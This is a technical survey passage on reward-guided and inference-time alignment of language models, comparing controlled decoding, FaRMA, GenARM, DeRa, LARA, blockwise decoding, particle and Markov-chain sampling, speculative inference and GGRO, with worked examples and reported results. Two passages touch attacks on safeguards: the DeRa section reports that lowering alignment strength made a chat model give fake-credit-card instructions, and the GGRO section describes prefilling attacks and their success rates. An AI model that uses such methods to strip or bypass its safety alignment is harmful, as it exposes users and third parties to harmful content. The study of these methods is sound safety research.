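Mudgal and colleagues remark that their token-wise problem is more restrictive than the usual one for whole responses. To see the difference, start from the tilted distribution over complete responses and work out what it implies for the next token. Adding up the tilted probabilities of every response that begins with y and z gives

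π_λ(z | x, y) ∝ π_ref(z | x, y) × E[exp(λ r)],

where E is the average over the base model's completions after z. The exact rule therefore uses log E[exp(λ r)] where Controlled Decoding uses λ E[r]. For small λ, the first quantity exceeds the second by about λ²/2 times the variance of the reward. The two rules nearly agree when steering is weak or when the prefix already settles how good the response will be. They differ when a token leaves the outcome open.

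Suppose the base model chooses A or B as the first token, each with probability one half. A always leads to a reward of 0.5. B leads to a reward of 0 or 1, each with probability one half under the base model. Both tokens have V = 0.5, so the token-wise rule never changes the probabilities of the first token. It changes probabilities only after B, where at λ = 4 it raises the probability of the ending with reward 1 from 50% to 98%.

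The table compares this with the tilted distribution whose divergence from the base model is the same, which has λ ≈ 2.4.

| | Base model | Token-wise rule | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first token is B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Probability of the good ending after B | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Expected reward | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| KL from the base model, in nats | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

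The token-wise rule undervalues B because V is calculated as if the base model will finish the response. The steered decoder will finish it instead, and will almost always choose the good ending. However large λ is, the token-wise rule's expected reward can't exceed 0.75 here, because half its responses start with A. The tilted distribution's expected reward approaches 1 as λ increases.

Rashid and colleagues point out that the exact rule requires summing over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length. A network could instead learn to predict E[exp(λ r)] from samples, but at large λ a few rare, high-reward completions dominate the average, so the estimates become noisy. The network would also need retraining for each new λ.

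FUDGE avoids the problem in one special case, when the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a finished response succeeds. E[exp(r)] is then the probability of success from the current prefix, so decoding with a perfect FUDGE classifier samples exactly from the tilted distribution at λ = 1. CD-FUDGE trained on the same reward does not, because it averages the logarithms instead of the probabilities.

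*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) criticises Controlled Decoding with a similar example. One prefix leads to rewards of 6 and −6 with equal probability, so its value is 0. Another always leads to a reward of 4. Controlled Decoding prefers the second prefix, although only the first can lead to the best response. PARGS can make the same mistake when the prefix of the best response also appears in many rejected responses, because it learns from how often responses with each prefix are preferred.

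Their alternative, FaRMA, gives each prefix the reward of its best possible completion. Searching for that completion would take too long, so training enforces a condition that links each token to the next:

V(x, y) = maximum over z of V(x, y, z).

Training alternates between the usual Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses and the squared difference between the two sides of this condition on prefixes of preferred responses. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training and a flexible enough network, a prefix that can lead to the best response scores at least as high as any other.

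That guarantee is not the same as optimality under a KL penalty. If we divide the exact score by λ, we get

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ r)],

which approaches the average reward as λ goes to zero and the maximum reward as λ grows without limit. Controlled Decoding uses one end of this range and FaRMA uses the other. In Rashid and colleagues' example, if the base model is equally likely to start with either prefix, the tilted distribution favours the safe one for λ below about 0.34 and the risky one above it. At weak reward strengths, Controlled Decoding's preference is therefore correct.

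The maximum also ignores how likely the best completion is. A token that leads to an excellent answer once in a million attempts gets full credit for it, even if the decoder is unlikely to find that answer. Rashid and colleagues argue that a value function should not depend on the base model, since the base model is what they want to improve. But the base model's probabilities determine how far the decoder must diverge from the base model to reach the good answer.

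FaRMA nevertheless did well in the paper's experiments. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, its summaries had an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS, 1.15 for Controlled Decoding and 0.98 for the base model. Two forms of training, PPO and Direct Preference Optimization, scored 2.05 and 2.08. In dialogue, FaRMA scored 1.80 and PARGS 1.63, but the standard errors were 0.18 and 0.17, too large to tell which method was better. The paper did not test best-of-N. FaRMA differs from the other methods in both its network architecture and its target, so the results cannot show how much using the maximum helped.

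### Using a language model as the score

A language model already produces a number for every possible next token, so it is a natural source of token-level scores. *GenARM* (2024) trains a language model π_r as its reward model and defines the reward of a response as the sum of log π_r(token | x, preceding tokens) over its tokens. Training uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry comparison of complete responses, but the sum divides each response's reward among its tokens. At each step, the decoder multiplies the base model's probabilities by π_r raised to the power λ and renormalises.

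In one example from the paper, the prompt asks how to deal with people who disagree with you. The trained model gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel", although nobody had labelled individual words. This form removes the freedom that Rashid and colleagues exploited in ARGS, because every prefix now has a reward that contributes to the total. The network and the data still determine how the total is divided among tokens, so a correct total does not guarantee that each word receives the right share.

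Another approach needs no reward model at decoding time. Suppose a developer has already used RLHF to train an aligned model π_al from an unaligned model π_un. If the training found the exact optimum at penalty β, then π_al is π_un tilted by exp(r/β). The ratio π_al/π_un therefore recovers exp(r/β), apart from a factor that is the same for every response to a prompt. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, use this ratio to change the strength of the alignment without further training. To multiply the reward strength by m, their method, DeRa, samples each token from

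softmax[m × logits of the aligned model + (1 − m) × logits of the unaligned model].

Setting m = 0 gives the unaligned model, and setting m = 1 gives the aligned one. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the alignment, and values above 1 strengthen it beyond what training produced.

The formula is exact for the probabilities of whole responses, but DeRa applies it one token at a time, which makes it an approximation except at m = 0 and m = 1. In the A-or-B example, if training has tilted the model exactly to λ = 2, then m = 2 targets the tilted distribution at λ = 4, which starts with B 79% of the time. DeRa starts with B 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the token-wise value rule. DeRa comes much closer because the aligned model's first-token probabilities already reflect the good ending available after B.

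Liu, Guo and colleagues show the effect of changing m by asking Zephyr-7b, a small open chat model, for help making a fake credit card. At m = 0 the model gave instructions. At m = 1/6 it declined to endorse crime but still offered a general overview, and at m = 1 it advised strongly against the idea. At m = 10 it still advised against the idea, but the text had misspelled words and missing spaces. They suggest using DeRa to find a promising strength and then retraining a single model at that strength, since retrained and realigned models behaved very similarly in their experiments.

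The ratio can come from two models other than the base model. In *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) steered larger GPT-2 models using the ratio from a tuned and an untuned copy of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Adding logits token by token this way requires all the models to share a vocabulary.

They also trained an ordinary prefix scorer with the FUDGE loss and compared it with the log-ratio. The log-ratio notably improved token-by-token steering towards positive film reviews, while the trained scorer had little effect. The trained scorer did better when the methods ranked longer chunks of text. One plausible reason is that a prefix scorer has to detect the small change in expected reward from a single token, and its errors may be larger than that change. The differences are larger over a chunk of many tokens, so they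 are easier to detect.

### The cost per token

A reward model that returns one number has to read every candidate separately, so k = 10 candidates require ten scorer passes per token, in addition to the base model's pass. If the scorer reread the whole text each time, it would process about 50,000 tokens for a 100-token response. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) avoids most of this work by using a reward model that reads only from left to right. Its internal results for earlier tokens stay valid as the text grows, so it can store them and process only the newly added token, for a total of about 1,000 tokens.

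A scorer with one output for every token in the vocabulary needs only one pass per step. FaRMA uses such a scorer, and Mudgal and colleagues describe Controlled Decoding as needing one scorer call per token.

| Source of the score | Extra computation per generated token |
|---|---|
| Reward model with one output (ARGS, PARGS, Reward-Augmented Decoding) | k scorer passes |
| Success classifier or value function (FUDGE, Controlled Decoding) | One pass with an output for every token, or k passes with a single output |
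| Maximum-value scorer (FaRMA) | One scorer pass |
| Token-by-token reward model (GenARM) | One reward-model pass |
| Aligned and unaligned versions of the same model (DeRa) | One pass of a second full-sized model |
| Separate tuned and untuned guide models | Two guide-model passes |

The number of passes matters less when the scorer is small relative to the base model. Rashid and colleagues estimate that PARGS with ten candidates adds 4.3 times the base model's computation when a DeBERTa reward model guides GPT-2 large. It adds only 0.47 times the base computation when the same reward model guides the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which is about 20 times the reward model's size. Best-of-10 always adds nine times the base computation, before counting the scorer.

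The single-pass design saves a lot of time when the scorer is as large as the base model. In the summarisation experiment with the 1-billion-parameter Llama, ARGS called its reward model an average of 597 times per response, while FaRMA called its own 53 times. Generating the test set took 32 minutes with ARGS, 5 with FaRMA and 2 with the base model alone. Controlled Decoding took 29 minutes, but that version scored ten candidates separately. A scorer with an output for every token would have removed most of the difference, so the gap between Controlled Decoding and FaRMA was due more to network design than to their definitions of value.

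DeRa doubles both decoding time and memory. Averaging the two models' weights into a single model avoids this overhead, but Liu, Guo and colleagues found that it performed worse than mixing the models' logits.

### Setting the strength and combining rewards

Because reward models differ in scale, developers usually try several values of λ on a validation set and stop before the text deteriorates.

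Token-level methods also make it easy to combine rewards. If V₁ and V₂ are value functions for helpfulness and brevity, the decoder can use the weighted sum λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ as its score. Mudgal and colleagues combine prefix scorers this way without further training. The sum is exact for the token-wise objective because expectation is linear, but not for the sequence-level score, because log E[exp(λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂)] does not generally split into a term for each reward.

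Choosing the weights is harder when one of the rewards is a safety requirement. An operator may know how much harm is acceptable on average, but not what penalty will achieve it. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, a paper from July 2026, calculate the penalty from the limit. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm. It maximises the usual KL-regularised objective subject to an average cost of at most τ. The solution replaces the reward with r − μc, where μ is the price of one unit of harm, and μ is the non-negative number that minimises

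β × average over prompts of log E[exp((r − μc)/β)] + μτ.

Here E averages over the base model's responses to a prompt. The slope of this function at μ is τ minus the average cost of the tilted policy. Raising μ never raises the average cost, so if the unpenalised policy breaks the limit, a binary search can find the μ at which the average cost equals τ. LARA runs this search once, on a small set of prompts with several base-model responses each, and then passes r − μc to any decoding method.

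The harm limit holds exactly for the tilted distribution over whole responses. Chittepu and colleagues also apply it to best-of-N, which only approximates that distribution, and their measurements support doing so. On test prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, penalty weights below the calibrated one broke the limit, and higher weights reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. They describe the calibrated weight as a heuristic for token-level methods because these methods do not sample from the tilted distribution.

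When separate reward and cost models judged responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, best-of-N with the calibrated μ had the best balance of helpfulness and harm among the decoding methods. Every token-level method was less helpful and less harmful than the base model. Safe RLHF, which changes the weights, had the best balance overall. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, changing μ made little difference to best-of-N. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to treat helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. This explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence for calibration depends on the reward and cost models.

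The same experiment reversed Rashid and colleagues' ranking of the token-level methods. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, CD-Q was the strongest of them, while ARGS and PARGS did poorly on helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to CD-Q's sounder definition of value. But they had to write their own version of CD-Q because no code was public, and Rashid and colleagues had used CD-FUDGE in the PARGS experiments. Both groups ran methods that others had designed, so the ranking of token-level scores is still unsettled.

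Wang, Lin and colleagues argue in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (February 2026) that the true reward is not the best one to give the decoder, because the KL penalty pulls the result back towards the base model's biases. In their example, a base model gives a politically left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral answer with probability 0.1. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Tilting by these true values at λ = 1 raises the neutral answer's probability only to 0.23, for an average value of 1.23. If the decoder uses rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the probability rises to 0.69 and the average value to 1.69.

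The paper treats the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer first commits to a reward between 0 and B and the model then responds with the corresponding tilted distribution. The designer's best choice is to give B to responses whose true reward is above a threshold m, and 0 to those below. The correct m equals the average true reward that the resulting policy achieves, and a bisection search finds it from a sample of base-model responses to the prompt. In practice, the paper replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, B × σ(α(r − m)), because small errors near a sharp threshold could change the reward from 0 to B.

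The theorem assumes a limit on the range of the reward. If KL divergence is the main constraint instead, the true reward is better. In the political example, the shaped reward has the same effect as using the true reward at λ = 3, and it increases the divergence from 0.07 to 1.00 nats. In the three-response example from the background section, with λ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 2, the best threshold reward gives 2 to response C and 0 to the others. This raises the expected true reward from 1.06 to 1.08, but it also raises the divergence from 0.30 to 0.41 nats. Tilting by the true reward at λ ≈ 1.17 also gives a divergence of 0.41 nats, but with an expected reward of 1.17.

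Practical decoders only approximate the tilted distribution, so shaping may still help them, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it does. They chose the best reward strength for each unshaped method, then kept it fixed when they added shaping. Shaping increased the average reward in all six comparisons. With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, Controlled Decoding improved from 3.09 to 3.23 on one dataset and from 3.10 to 3.37 on another. ARGS improved from 3.23 to 3.33 and from 3.26 to 3.40. GPT-4 rated the shaped version at least as good as the unshaped one in 67% of comparisons on average. Counting ties as successes inflates that figure, because two equally good methods would also score above 50%.

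In Controlled Decoding, the shaping happens before the scorer is trained and adds no overhead during decoding. In ARGS, it adds about 0.0003 seconds per token. But shaping cannot fix a scorer that has learned nothing useful. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, Controlled Decoding did not improve on the base model even with the original reward, so Wang and colleagues excluded it from their comparisons on that model.

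## Steering in blocks and by resampling, with the measured trade-offs

A decoder can also select blocks of tokens, which are longer than single tokens but shorter than complete responses. Mudgal and colleagues propose blockwise controlled decoding alongside their token-level method. The base model generates N independent continuations of M tokens each, and the prefix scorer rates the text so far with each continuation attached. The decoder keeps the highest-scoring block and repeats the process from the end of that block until it chooses one that ends the response.

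The block length M determines whether the method behaves more like token-level control or best-of-N. When M is longer than any response, there is only one block, and the method is best-of-N with the prefix scorer as the reward model. When M = 1, the decoder chooses among N sampled next tokens, so N replaces λ in controlling the strength of steering.

For the same N, blockwise decoding generates about as many tokens as best-of-N, but a user can start reading after the first M tokens instead of waiting for all N responses to finish. Blockwise decoding can also reach a given reward with a much smaller N. Suppose a response has three blocks, each independently good with probability 1/4, and succeeds only if all three are good. The base model then succeeds once in 64 responses. With N = 6 and a perfect scorer, blockwise decoding finds a good block at each stage with probability 1 − 0.75⁶ = 82%,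 so it succeeds 56% of the time. Best-of-6 succeeds only 9% of the time, and best-of-N needs about 51 complete responses to reach 56%.

In this example, blockwise decoding uses fewer samples than best-of-N with the same success rate, but it diverges more from the base model (1.80 nats versus 1.63). When there are only two reward levels, best-of-N has the lowest possible divergence for its success rate. Blockwise decoding also improves the early blocks of some responses that later fail, which adds divergence without adding reward.

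### A bound on the divergence

Given the text so far, the chosen block is a best-of-N draw from the base model's distribution over next blocks, with the prefix scorer as the reward. The best-of-N bound holds for any reward, so each choice adds at most log N − (N−1)/N nats. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its blocks, each given the text before it, so the divergences of the separate choices also add up. A response of L tokens has ⌈L/M⌉ blocks, which is L/M rounded up, and therefore

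KL(blockwise policy ‖ π_ref) ≤ [log N − (N−1)/N] × average of ⌈L/M⌉.

With N = 4 and 100-token responses, the bound is 2.5 nats for blocks of 32 tokens and 8.3 nats for blocks of 8.

The bound is loose for short blocks because the N draws often repeat one another. For example, suppose a block is one token long and the base model samples one of two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With N = 4, the true divergence is 0.22 nats if the rare token scores higher and 0.10 nats if the common one does. The bound is 0.64 nats in both cases.

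### The Controlled Decoding experiments

Mudgal and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 and 2024 on PaLM 2, a Google model family that newer ones have since replaced, so the numbers are dated. The experiments are still useful because they compare token-level, blockwise, best-of-N and trained policies on the same axes. The base model and the prefix scorers were all versions of PaLM 2-XXS, a very small member of the family.

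The first experiment applied the length reward from the background section to replies to Reddit conversations, so the proxy and the true goal were the same. Blockwise CD-Q with N = 6 reached about the same length and divergence as best-of-50. Their divergence bounds, 0.96 nats per block for CD-Q and 2.93 nats per response for best-of-50, agree if the average reply has about three blocks. Both methods, as well as token-level control, had a better trade-off between length and divergence than the trained baselines PPO, Direct Preference Optimization and IPO.

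Blockwise decoding did much worse with the CD-FUDGE scorer than with CD-Q. The researchers found that CD-FUDGE gave much noisier predictions of the length of finished replies, and they suspect that this noise caused the difference. This is plausible because choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to select the block whose score has the largest positive error.

For helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's public preference data and used a much larger PaLM 2 model as the judge. Token-level control improved little on the baselines. Blockwise decoding raised the win rate substantially with either scorer, but neither version matched best-of-N.

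One possible reason is that the prefix scorers were less accurate than the reward model. On 1,500 test pairs with known human preferences, the reward model chose the preferred response 70.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for CD-Q and 62.9% for CD-FUDGE, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are for complete responses, which should be easier to judge than prefixes. On training pairs, the reward model reached 80.4%, but the prefix scorers still reached only 62% to 63%, so they did not fit even their training data well. Mudgal and colleagues attribute this to noise in that data. Best-of-N thus selected once with the more accurate scorer, while blockwise decoding selected several times with a less accurate one. The paper does not test best-of-N with the prefix scorer, which would have shown how much of the gap came from the scorer.

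Best-of-N also won on summaries of Reddit posts, again with the large PaLM 2 model as the judge. Blockwise CD-Q beat IPO there.

In another experiment, blockwise CD-FUDGE made replies longer when it used only the helpfulness and harmlessness score. Adding a negative length score as a second reward brought their length back to the base model's level without retraining, but lowered the win rate. Some of the original gain therefore depended on longer replies, though the experiment can't show whether the extra length made them more useful or merely appealed to the judge.

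The researchers then varied the block size in the dialogue task. Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate at a given divergence. They did not try blocks longer than 32 tokens, because the saving over best-of-N would have disappeared.

A last experiment fixed N, the number of responses decoded in parallel. The length reward is simple, and the CD-Q scorer predicted it well. On this reward, blockwise CD-Q on the base model beat best-of-N on a model trained with Direct Preference Optimization at N = 4, 8 and 16, and its lead grew with N. For helpfulness and harmlessness, both decoding methods started from the trained model with N = 4 and performed equally well.

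### What the curves compare

These experiments plot reward or win rate against KL divergence, but the divergence figures do not all mean the same thing.

| Method | How the study obtained the KL divergence | Tokens generated per response returned |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Direct Preference Optimization, IPO | Estimate from sampled responses | One response's worth |
| Token-level controlled decoding | Estimate from sampled responses | One response's worth |
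| Best-of-N | Upper bound | N responses' worth |
| Blockwise controlled decoding | Upper bound per block × number of blocks | About N responses' worth |

Using upper bounds on divergence can only make best-of-N and blockwise decoding look worse, so it cannot explain their wins over the trained policies. The blockwise bound is probably looser, however, which could account for part of best-of-N's advantage over blockwise decoding in dialogue and summarisation. The same problem affects the block-size experiment, since cutting M from 32 to 8 roughly quadruples the bound whether or not the true divergence rises that much. The divergence can be estimated directly, because each choice of block adds on average log N + (N−1) log u, where u is the calibrated reward of the chosen block. Estimating u requires drawing extra blocks from the base model at every step.

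The token-level method has a different disadvantage, because it balances value against the divergence of the next token, while the plots show the divergence of the whole response, which is the sum of the token-level divergences. At 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token response diverges by 2 nats and a 500-token response by 10. Mudgal and colleagues note that this choice of axis favours PPO, Direct Preference Optimization and IPO, which directly optimise the trade-off shown in the plots.

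Compute needs its own axis because best-of-50 and blockwise decoding with N = 6 sit at almost the same point on the length plot, although best-of-50 generates about eight times as many tokens. Even token counts leave out scorer calls, memory and waiting time. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes methods that compare finished responses from methods that use scores on unfinished text to decide where to use more computation. It argues that a single "budget" figure makes the two kinds hard to compare, and that studies should report resources separately when they have no common unit.

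### Weighted particles

Blockwise decoding keeps one block and discards the others for good, and it does not sample from the tilted distribution. Sequential Monte Carlo, a family of methods from statistics, keeps many partial responses, called particles, and moves computation towards the promising ones. It needs a positive function ψ that rates partial text, and it works as follows:

1. The base model extends each of N particles by some number of tokens.
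2. Each particle receives a weight equal to ψ of its text now, divided by ψ of its text at the previous resampling.
3. The program draws N particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Promising particles multiply and poor ones disappear.
4. The cycle repeats until the responses are complete, when ψ must equal exp(λ r). A last weighted draw picks the response to return.

*Twisted* sequential Monte Carlo uses a ψ that accounts for the final reward before generation ends. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) calls ψ a twist function and develops ways to learn it. The ideal ψ is E[exp(λ r)], the quantity in the exact token-level rule.

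A poor choice of ψ wastes particles but doesn't change the target. When the weights along a response are multiplied together, the intermediate values of ψ cancel, leaving only exp(λ r) and a constant. The output therefore converges to the tilted distribution as N grows.

The A-or-B example from the previous section shows the benefit. The token-wise value rule chose B only half the time, compared with 79% for the tilted distribution at λ = 4. Suppose ψ makes the same mistake of rating A and B equally, and 100 particles split evenly between them. Each of the 50 A responses (reward 0.5) has a final weight of 7.4, each of the 25 good B responses (reward 1) has 54.6, and each of the 25 bad ones (reward 0) has 1, so the last draw picks B with probability 79%.

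The weights also provide estimates of log Z, the logarithm of the sum that is infeasible to compute directly. This makes it possible to measure how far a policy is from the optimum, instead of only how far it is from the base model. Rearranging the derivation in the background section gives

KL(π ‖ π_λ) = log Z − average over π of [λ r − log(π/π_ref)].

Sampling from π gives the average, so upper and lower bounds on log Z become bounds on the divergence. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* uses this approach to measure the divergence from the target in both directions. Its new upper bound on log Z requires an exact sample from the target, which is not always available. The formula also requires the probability that π assigns to its own responses, and best-of-N and blockwise decoding do not provide this probability directly.

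The main practical danger is that resampling copies a few particles and discards the rest. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, tested particle resampling on 500 competition mathematics problems with two versions of Qwen3-1.7B, one pretrained only and one tuned for chat. They ran 100 particles per problem and resampled every 50 tokens. They scored responses with the language model itself, for example by asking it whether its answer was correct, so the experiment does not test a learned reward. With most scores, 8 to 30 of the 100 responses were distinct, compared with almost 100 under independent sampling.

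This loss of variety is harmful when early scores are misleading. With the self-checking score, the pretrained model's accuracy on a single sample fell from 48.8% to 33.7% under particle resampling, but rose from 48.8% to 55.2% under a Markov chain method. The choice made little difference on the chat model, where accuracy was 80.1% with neither method, 81.1% with particle resampling and 81.5% with the Markov chain method.

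Cheng and colleagues tested a basic version of the method, without a learned twist function or an adaptive resampling schedule. Their printed formula also makes each weight proportional to the current score, without dividing by the score at the previous resampling. If their program follows it literally, early scores count several times, which would worsen the collapse. They cite a more favourable result from Puri and colleagues (2025), who used a process reward model, trained to score the steps of a solution, and reported 4 to 16 times better scaling with particles than with deterministic search.

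### Markov chains over responses

QAlign, the method of *Sample, Don't Search*, starts with a complete response and repeatedly rewrites its ending. At each step it picks a random position in the current response y, keeps the text before that position, and lets the base model write a new ending, which gives a candidate y′. It accepts the candidate with probability

min{1, exp(λ [r(x, y′) − r(x, y)]) × |y| / |y′|},

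where |y| is the length of y in tokens. If it rejects the candidate, the old response stays. With λ = 2 and equal lengths, the chain accepts every improvement, and accepts a candidate whose reward is 1 lower 14% of the time.

This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown. Z cancels because the rule compares only two responses. The base model's probabilities also cancel, because the base model writes the candidate endings, so QAlign needs no logits and can work through a commercial interface that returns only text. The length ratio corrects for the different number of positions at which a rewrite can start.

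The chain converges to the tilted distribution from any starting response, but the theorem does not give the number of steps required. Convergence can be slow when a good response needs a different opening, because a step must restart from an early position and happen to produce a good continuation. Steps within one chain must also run in sequence, whereas best-of-N can generate all its samples at once.

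QAlign then chooses one answer from the chain by majority vote. For open-ended tasks, it returns the response whose wording overlaps most with the others. Because the evaluation includes this step, some of QAlign's advantage over best-of-N may come from the vote rather than the sampling.

The paper's broader test used Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with the general-purpose reward model released alongside it. Every method had 1,024 samples per question, and the figures are average accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following.

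| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5% |
| Vote weighted by exp(λ × reward) | 59.2% |
| Majority vote | 62.3% |
| QAlign | 67.1% |
| Majority vote, after training with Direct Preference Optimization | 65.6% |

The weighted vote is the most informative comparison, because with unlimited samples it would give the same answers as QAlign. It reweights independent responses from the base model, so it depends on drawing good ones by chance, while QAlign builds on good openings it has already found. QAlign led the weighted vote by 7.9 points, but about two-thirds of that lead came from the instruction-following benchmark, where QAlign scored 75.4% and the weighted vote 49.5%. On harder mathematics problems, QAlign scored 58.0% and the weighted vote 53.0%. The trained model with majority voting was slightly ahead of QAlign on three of the five benchmarks, and QAlign's higher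 average came from harder mathematics and truthfulness.

Methods can use different amounts of compute for the same number of samples. A QAlign step rewrites only about half a response on average, so 1,024 steps generate roughly half as many tokens as 1,024 independent samples. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the Markov chains generated more tokens than the particles did. Each of the 100 chains took 10 steps and generated about six responses' worth of tokens, while each particle generated about one. Their paper gives no run times, so it can't show that Markov chains work better for a fixed compute budget.

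### Drafts from a smaller model

Most of the time in best-of-N goes to generating text with a large model, one token after another. Checking existing text is much faster, because the model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a single parallel pass. Speculative decoding uses this to speed up plain sampling, with a small model writing drafts for the large one to check. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) extends the idea to reward-guided decoding.

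Call the small model π_S and the large one π_B. The target is π_B tilted by exp(λ r), but the drafts come from π_S, so the method corrects the reward of each draft:

corrected reward = r(x, y) + (1/λ) log[π_B(y | x) / π_S(y | x)].

Running soft best-of-N on the small model's drafts with this corrected reward approximates the tilted version of the large model. The method works one reasoning step at a time. The small model drafts N versions of the next step, a process reward model scores them, and the decoder picks one by the soft best-of-N rule. If the chosen draft's corrected reward is below a threshold, the decoder discards it and runs soft best-of-N on steps from the large model instead.

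The experiments used λ = 20 and a threshold of 0.5. A draft with a reward of 0.9 that is 10,000 times less probable under the large model than under the small one has a corrected reward of 0.9 − 9.2/20 = 0.44, so the decoder rejects it. Geuter and colleagues give an example of a correct step that their system rejected because the large model would have worded it very differently.

Their guarantee covers a single step without the fallback to the large model. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) restates it as a bound for any given number of drafts, which is equivalent to

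KL(π_λ ‖ output) ≤ log[1 + (C e^(2λR) − 1)/N].

R is the largest possible reward, and C is the average of (π_B/π_S)² over the small model's drafts. C equals 1 when the two models agree, and it is infinite if the small model never writes something that the large model might. The bound falls to zero as N grows, but it is too loose to be very informative at practical settings. With λ = 20, R = 1 and N = 16, it is at least 37 nats even if the two models are identical. The support for the method therefore comes from experiments.

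Those experiments used mathematics and science benchmarks. With N = 16 and a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model drafting for a 14-billion-parameter one, the system completed 0.83 reasoning steps per second, versus 0.55 for soft best-of-N on the large model alone. Its accuracy was 3% lower in relative terms. It also took slightly more steps per problem, so the largest reduction in total time across all settings was 28%. The 7-billion-parameter reward model used a significant share of the time, and a smaller one would probably reduce the time further.

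The correction to the reward seems to matter. An earlier method by Liao and colleagues (2025) accepts drafts based on their raw reward alone. In the same experiments, it accepted 95% to 98% of drafts and was about as accurate as soft best-of-N on the small model. Guided Speculative Inference accepted 77% to 92% of drafts and was clearly more accurate.

### Tree search and reward gradients

Unlike blockwise decoding, which follows a single line of text, tree search keeps several partial responses, extends each in more than one way, and drops the branches with low scores. This lets the decoder recover when an early choice turns out badly. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2025) present one such method, DARWIN, in *Reward-Guided Tree Search for Inference Time Alignment of Large Language Models*. They report that it outperformed best-of-N and ARGS on two benchmarks of chat quality, AlpacaEval 2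 and MT-Bench, and performed comparably to models trained on preferences. Dropping low-scoring branches does not in general produce samples from the tilted distribution, since that would require weights like those of the particle methods.

Tree search also depends on scoring unfinished text. *TreeBoN* (2024) tested an ordinary reward model on the first third of longer responses and found that its scores correlated little with the reward for the full response, even when the partial text ended at a natural break. A search that prunes branches by these scores will discard good ones almost at random.

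All the methods so far choose among texts that a language model has sampled. If the base model almost never writes a good opening, they need a great many samples to find one. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, insert tokens that the base model might not have sampled at all. Their method, GGRO, has four steps:

1. While the base model writes, the decoder tracks the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model is unsure how to continue. It marks a position when the entropy exceeds a threshold.
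2. The decoder computes the gradient of the reward with respect to the token at that position. This estimates how the reward would change if each token in the vocabulary stood there.
3. It inserts the token with the best estimate, and the base model continues until the next uncertain position.
4. It repeats the insertion a few times for the same segment and keeps the version with the highest reward.

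The paper's selection formula has a minus sign that would favour tokens expected to lower the reward. This contradicts the accompanying explanation and is probably a notation error.

GGRO has no guarantee about its output distribution, and its divergence from the base model could be large. If the decoder always inserts a token that the base model gives a 1% probability, that position alone adds 4.6 nats to the divergence. At the threshold the paper recommends for safety prompts, inserted tokens made up about 10% of the text.

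The largest gain was on safety. Lin and Zhang used a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer to a harmful request and the model has to continue it. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 alone, 34.3% with best-of-64 and 26.2% with GGRO. Insertion plausibly helps here because the attacker's opening has already made refusals rare. GGRO refused more harmless requests than best-of-64 (3.6% compared with 0.4%), but fewer than the base model alone (6.0%). With a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a weaker reward model, the attack succeeded almost as often with GGRO (59.4%) as with the best rival method (60.5%).

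### Comparisons at equal compute

Lin and Zhang also timed the methods, so their study comes closest of these 2026 studies to comparing methods at equal compute. The table gives their results with the larger Llama model on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The times are for 100 questions.

| Method | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| ARGS (token level) | 51.4% | 1,455 |
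| CBS (segment level) | 51.2% | 1,860 |
| Best-of-64 | 52.5% | 1,293 |
| Rejection sampling | 53.2% | 567 |
| CARDS (segment level) | 50.3% | 528 |
| GGRO | 54.0% | 367 |

GGRO's speed advantage depended on response length. On dialogue replies of at most 150 tokens, GGRO was slower than best-of-64, taking 252 minutes compared with 201. Run times also depend on the software and on how many samples fit on the graphics processor at once, and GGRO's developers ran all the rival methods themselves.

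In an ablation that removes the gradients, GGRO becomes a form of blockwise best-of-N whose blocks end where the base model is uncertain. This version still scored 52.9% on MMLU-Pro, about the same as best-of-64, so most of the benefit on reasoning came from choosing among segments. On the safety test, removing the gradients raised the attack success rate from 26% to 38%, which is worse than best-of-64.

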